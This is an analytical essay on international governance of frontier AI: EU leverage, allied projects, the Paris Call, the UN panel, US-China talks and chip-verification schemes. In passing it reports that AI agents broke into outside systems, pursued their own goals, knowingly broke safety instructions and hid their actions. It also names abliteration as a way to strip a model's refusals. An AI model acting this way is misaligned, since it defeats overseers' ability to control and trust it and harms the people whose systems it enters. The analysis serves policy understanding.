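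A state that slows training by its own developers gives up part of their lead, and nobody is much safer if a foreign rival soon builds the same model with fewer precautions. How a company supervises its own use of AI also affects other countries. The agent that entered an Australian government website in June belonged to a company in California, so Australia had no say in how the company supervised it. Once a developer anywhere publishes a model's weights, people everywhere can copy them, whatever their own governments have decided.

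States can act together in several ways, and the table compares four of them.

| Form of joint action | Membership | Power over developers | Verification | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common market (the EU) | 27 states | Can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model from Europe | The AI Office can demand documents and test models | Years to pass a law, much less to apply it |
| Shared project (only proposed) | The US and chosen allies | Full control of the project's own models, none over outsiders | Members could see the project's records | Years to start |
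| Declarations and scientific bodies | From nine states in the Paris Call to nearly all in the UN | None | Depends on what companies publish or volunteer | Weeks |
| Agreement between rivals (the US and China) | Two states | Whatever each government has over its own companies | None so far | A day for a promise, probably years for inspections |

### What the EU can demand of foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, who keeps technical documents ready for the AI Office. The European Commission set up this office in May 2024 to implement and enforce the act, according to its *What the EU does*. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and its developer has to assess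 and reduce them. If a serious risk remains, the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

Most of these powers apply only once a model reaches the market. The act exempts research and development before that point, and it does not cover military uses. A developer that kept its most dangerous model inside its offices in California would have very few obligations to the EU.

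The EU can use the threat of losing access to its market to make AI companies provide documents, run tests and fix problems, but probably not to make them slow the development of frontier models. Suppose a fifth of Anthropic's sales came from the EU. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, leaving would cost it about $14 billion a year, so it would accept extensive risk-reporting requirements to stay. But suppose the EU asked it to hold back new models worldwide for a year, and this stopped its sales from growing by $5.4 billion each quarter. The company would lose about $54 billion over the year, far more than it would lose by leaving Europe.

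A developer can also comply with European rules by releasing a model there late or not at all. In 2024 Meta's licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that could process images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Still, European rules can help people elsewhere. A developer that tests a model for the AI Office has the results wherever it operates, and would find it harder to tell an American regulator later that it had not tested the model.

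### Buying access or building a model

The Commission recognised Europe's weak position in its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which mentions "external dependencies of the AI stack", according to the newsletter article *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*. Independent experts who published a strategy in September 2026 warned more bluntly that the EU could become irrevocably dependent on a handful of foreign governments and individuals, as trend.at reports in *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

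Europe could respond by building its own frontier model or by securing access to foreign ones. Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) cover both in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* but concentrate on access, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. They estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion over the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*. That is roughly €267 billion a year, more than the EU's annual budget and about 1.5% of its members' combined output.

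Schnitzer and colleagues want Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*. Contributors to their strategy include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but Schnitzer and colleagues stress that it is not a consensus document. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto.

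The emphasis on access is sensible given the cost of the alternative, but access is hard to guarantee. Even if Anthropic had contractually promised its French customers uninterrupted service, the June export directive would still have cut them off. A reliable guarantee would have to come from the US government, which would need a reason to keep it. Data centres in Europe would help a little, since American developers are short of computing power and would not want to lose any. They would also let Europeans run open-weight models if better models became unavailable.

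Europe has more leverage in the chip industry, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But these machines contain American parts, so each side could withhold something the other needs. Withholding the machines would also harm Europe's own supply of chips, so the threat is more useful for deterring a cut-off than for forcing American companies to be careful.

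### A shared project among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together, in partnership with private companies. His argument starts from cost. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and he thinks a run 10,000 times as large would be possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips, as much power as a city of a million people and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the largest companies and richest states could pay for it alone, so other countries would have to share a project or depend on someone else's.

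Belfield wants the partnership to grow in five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot project.
2. They carry it out.
3. They increase their investment gradually, depending on the results.
4. They bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership.
5. They seek agreements with adversaries.

He expects such a project to be more legitimate, more secure and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Training would take place at a few heavily guarded sites. This would be an improvement, because when he wrote, no AI company had security likely to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees.

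Belfield accepts that building such institutions may take years or decades. He also concedes that the case for them would be much weaker if more computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers found ways to train with far less of it. This is a serious qualification because developers improve their methods every year.

Sharing the work has other drawbacks. If each of ten partner countries had a 2% chance a year of letting a spy copy the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 18%. Keeping the weights in one country would reduce that risk, but the host could then cut off its partners, as Washington cut off foreign users in June. The partners could divide the cryptographic keys so that nobody can run or alter the model unless several governments agree. That would protect the smaller members but might slow the response to an emergency, so any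 one member should be able to stop the model, with the agreement of several needed to restart it.

The order of the phases is also risky, because China would watch its rivals pool their developers through four phases before anyone offered it an agreement. As in the race model, the project would help only if China did not respond with a larger effort. The partners could reduce this risk by starting talks with Beijing during the pilot, when they would still have something to offer in exchange for restraint.

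### Shares for everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests a less centralised arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would keep developing the most advanced AI under government regulation, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Countries without such companies would then profit from their success and have less reason to sabotage them or start rivals. Bostrom doesn't consider the arrangement ideal, but it relies on familiar company law and needs no new international body.

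Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would achieve part of this. But owning shares does not mean steering the company, and Anthropic's founders will keep a majority of the ordinary votes. A 1% stake would have cost $9.65 billion at the company's valuation in May, more than Barbados produces in a year. Many of the countries with the least influence could therefore own almost no shares unless rich states or the companies gave them some.

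Wider ownership would also give more governments the conflict of interest that comes with a public stake. If pension funds in fifty countries depended on a developer's growth, those countries' governments would have some reason to oppose a delay. Open investment would do much more to share AI's profits than to share control over it, because the state where the company is based would still hold legal power over it, including the power to freeze foreigners' shares in a crisis.

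### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories and leaves the text open to more. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

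Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris Call. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The most important signatory companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, are all American, so the states that signed have little direct authority over them.

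The developers' firmest promise is to be able to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use, which market rules mostly don't cover. They also promise to disclose known risks and to support independent testing, though only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and all the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format.

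The declaration's wording is much weaker on warnings between countries. The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadlines, common limits on risk or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. The official versions also differ on verification. The Dutch text and the host's own version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" in a list of urgent aims, but the Canadian text omits it.

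CeSIA is right, but a few of the promises are specific enough for outsiders to check. Anyone will be able to see whether the evaluation results are published. A signatory government could also ask Anthropic or OpenAI to demonstrate its shutdown mechanism to independent observers, and a refusal would be informative.

Such declarations have multiplied. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, and that France did not sign. This was apparently the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* attributes to Finland's president and Norway's prime minister. Seven weeks later the Paris signatories cited that call as groundwork for their own. Libnanews'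 *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain now wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which at least includes both the United States and China.

### A scientific panel and a one-year deadline

The UN can bring in far more states, but it has no power over AI developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from all regions. The panel published its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September. That was 26 days after OpenAI's technical report, which is very fast for an international body.

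*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the release that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued with the brief, defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrict or stop an AI that acts on its own. The panel found that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices. It was more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security because a local failure could spread across borders, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

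In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the brief treats a company's failure as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary corporate liability. They also find the panel's workings opaque. Their first objection is partly fair, since OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue. But holding the company liable would not by itself explain why the agents ignored their instructions, and other developers need that explanation to prevent the same failure. The panel's larger weakness is that its task is to assess existing evidence, and it cannot demand a developer's records.

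UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to act on AI risks as well as assess them. On 23 November, at the close of a summit in Barbados, he urged states to develop within a year a framework for managing those risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the work should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that AI companies must be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

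At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)), so someone else will have to hold states to his deadline. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

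History gives little reason to expect success within a year. Chesterman argues that major change in international institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When states discussed AI at a UN summit in 2024, they did not want an ambitious new body and lacked the money for one. Chesterman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Montreal Protocol, through which states acted quickly to protect the ozone layer.

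Companies may agree on standards for reporting AI incidents before the UN does. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how developers report incidents. If it starts on time, the UN will still be negotiating when companies are already using their own definitions, and states may find it easiest to adopt those.

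### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the developers that the other arrangements cannot. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's written account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement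 released after the talks included that agreement.

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was narrow and had no means of enforcement, but each side could later quote the other's words. An unwritten promise to keep humans involved in all military decisions is much broader but commits the two countries to less, because they may not agree on what it means. For example, an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in each decision, but may have too little time to judge the advice.

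The incident channel may be more valuable than the guardrails. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, Beijing might reasonably suspect an attack by the US government. A prompt explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation, and neither side would have to trust the other's inspectors. But Washington could explain the break-in only if it knew what had happened. OpenAI was slow to report the Medicare case even to Australia, an American ally, so the channel would need a rule requiring developers to report incidents to their own government within hours.

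Both governments have reason to go further, because neither would benefit from a model that nobody could control. In November *Qiushi*, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. But each government might suspect the other of using an agreement to catch up in secret, so verification is very important.

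### What inspectors could check

Belfield starts with chips because so few companies can make them. Each product that nuclear exporters restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. States could give every advanced chip a unique number, record each sale and visit owners at random to check that they still have the chips. An international agency modelled on the IAEA could combine these records with visits to data centres.

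Inspectors could also check whether data centres use their chips as reported. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is working on, which protects the company's secrets.

A small sample is enough to detect large-scale cheating. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 of its 100,000 chips as idle while secretly using them to train a model. Each challenge has a 10% chance of reaching one of those chips. With 22 challenges, the auditor has about a 90% chance of finding at least one, and with 44, about 99%. If the operator instead claimed that the 10,000 chips were serving customers, the same test would find nothing wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing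 answers, so from outside, this training can look much like serving customers.

| What inspectors examine | What they could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many advanced chips each owner has | Smuggled chips, and those of makers that have not joined |
| Data centres | Where the large ones are and how much power they use | Small sites, or several sites working together |
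| Training runs | Roughly how much computing a declared run used | Better methods, or training disguised as ordinary use |
| Finished models | How a model behaves in tests | A better model kept in reserve, or behaviour that the tests do not provoke |

Better training methods would make inspection harder every year. Belfield's 2030 training run would need 5 gigawatts, which nobody could hide. But if the power needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run five years later would need only about 21 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory. An agreement on computing can therefore gain some time, but states would have to use that time to develop safeguards that still work when many people can train such a model.

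### States without a frontier developer

Most states would be bound or affected by these arrangements without building a frontier model themselves. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, who hosted the November summit, argued that a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people (谭 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, in Chinese). She wants every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of chips that governments, businesses and charities would fund together.

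A pool of 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, about what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in three days. The pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, but testing takes much less computing. Members could use it to test how a model behaves in local languages, hospitals or banks, which tests in California may never cover. They could also run an open-weight model on it if a foreign government cut off access to hosted models.

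Görgen, writing from a Global South perspective, complains that the companies and the US government are writing the rules without the rest of the world. His account fits the White House accord, under which no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance include poorer states, but these bodies have the least power over developers.

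A powerful bloc could make the inequality worse. Under the Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give states a strong incentive to join. But a poor country might be denied certification because it could not afford the regulators, while the countries that wrote the standards kept their lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, his model for the agreement, has caused resentment over a similar inequality. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, and many other members think the five have not kept that promise.

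The objection is a good reason to change the terms of joint control but not to abandon it, since an uncontrolled race would probably leave poorer states further behind. Belfield wants the agency to share the benefits of AI as well as enforce safeguards. The agency could pay for regulators in poorer states and exempt small purchases of chips, because a university with a few hundred chips cannot train a frontier model. Its members could also elect part of its governing board from states without a developer, which have the clearest interest in learning about accidents quickly.

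### What published weights do to each arrangement

All four forms of joint action are weaker against open-weight models. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they cannot search every drive.

The EU can fine a developer that publishes a dangerous model in breach of the AI Act, and it can make websites in Europe remove the file. But it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and Europeans can still get the model from servers elsewhere. A ban on use would still restrain hospitals and banks, which obey the law, but not criminals.

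A shared project would keep its weights secret, but its lead would last only until someone published a comparable model. Before then, the partners would have to organise repairs to vulnerable systems as carefully as they organised the training.

The Paris signatories only acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards. They mention abliteration, a technique for finding and suppressing the internal activity that makes a model refuse requests. They also want to preserve the benefits of open development, and some signatories depend on it, since Mistral publishes weights and Hugging Face distributes them. These benefits are real because researchers can study a model they can download, and no foreign government can switch it off. But the promised shutdown mechanisms apply only to models within the developer's control, so they do not cover downloaded weights.

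China and the United States, though rivals, have the best chance of dealing with the problem at its source, because their companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Neither government can control who downloads these models, even if each might like its own companies' free models to win customers abroad. A criminal could use an American model against a Chinese bank as easily as the reverse. The two governments could therefore agree on a short list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and require tests for them before anyone publishes a model's weights. Each could run the same tests on the other's models after publication. This would not undo a dangerous release, but it would show whether the other side was keeping the agreement, without sending inspectors across a border.
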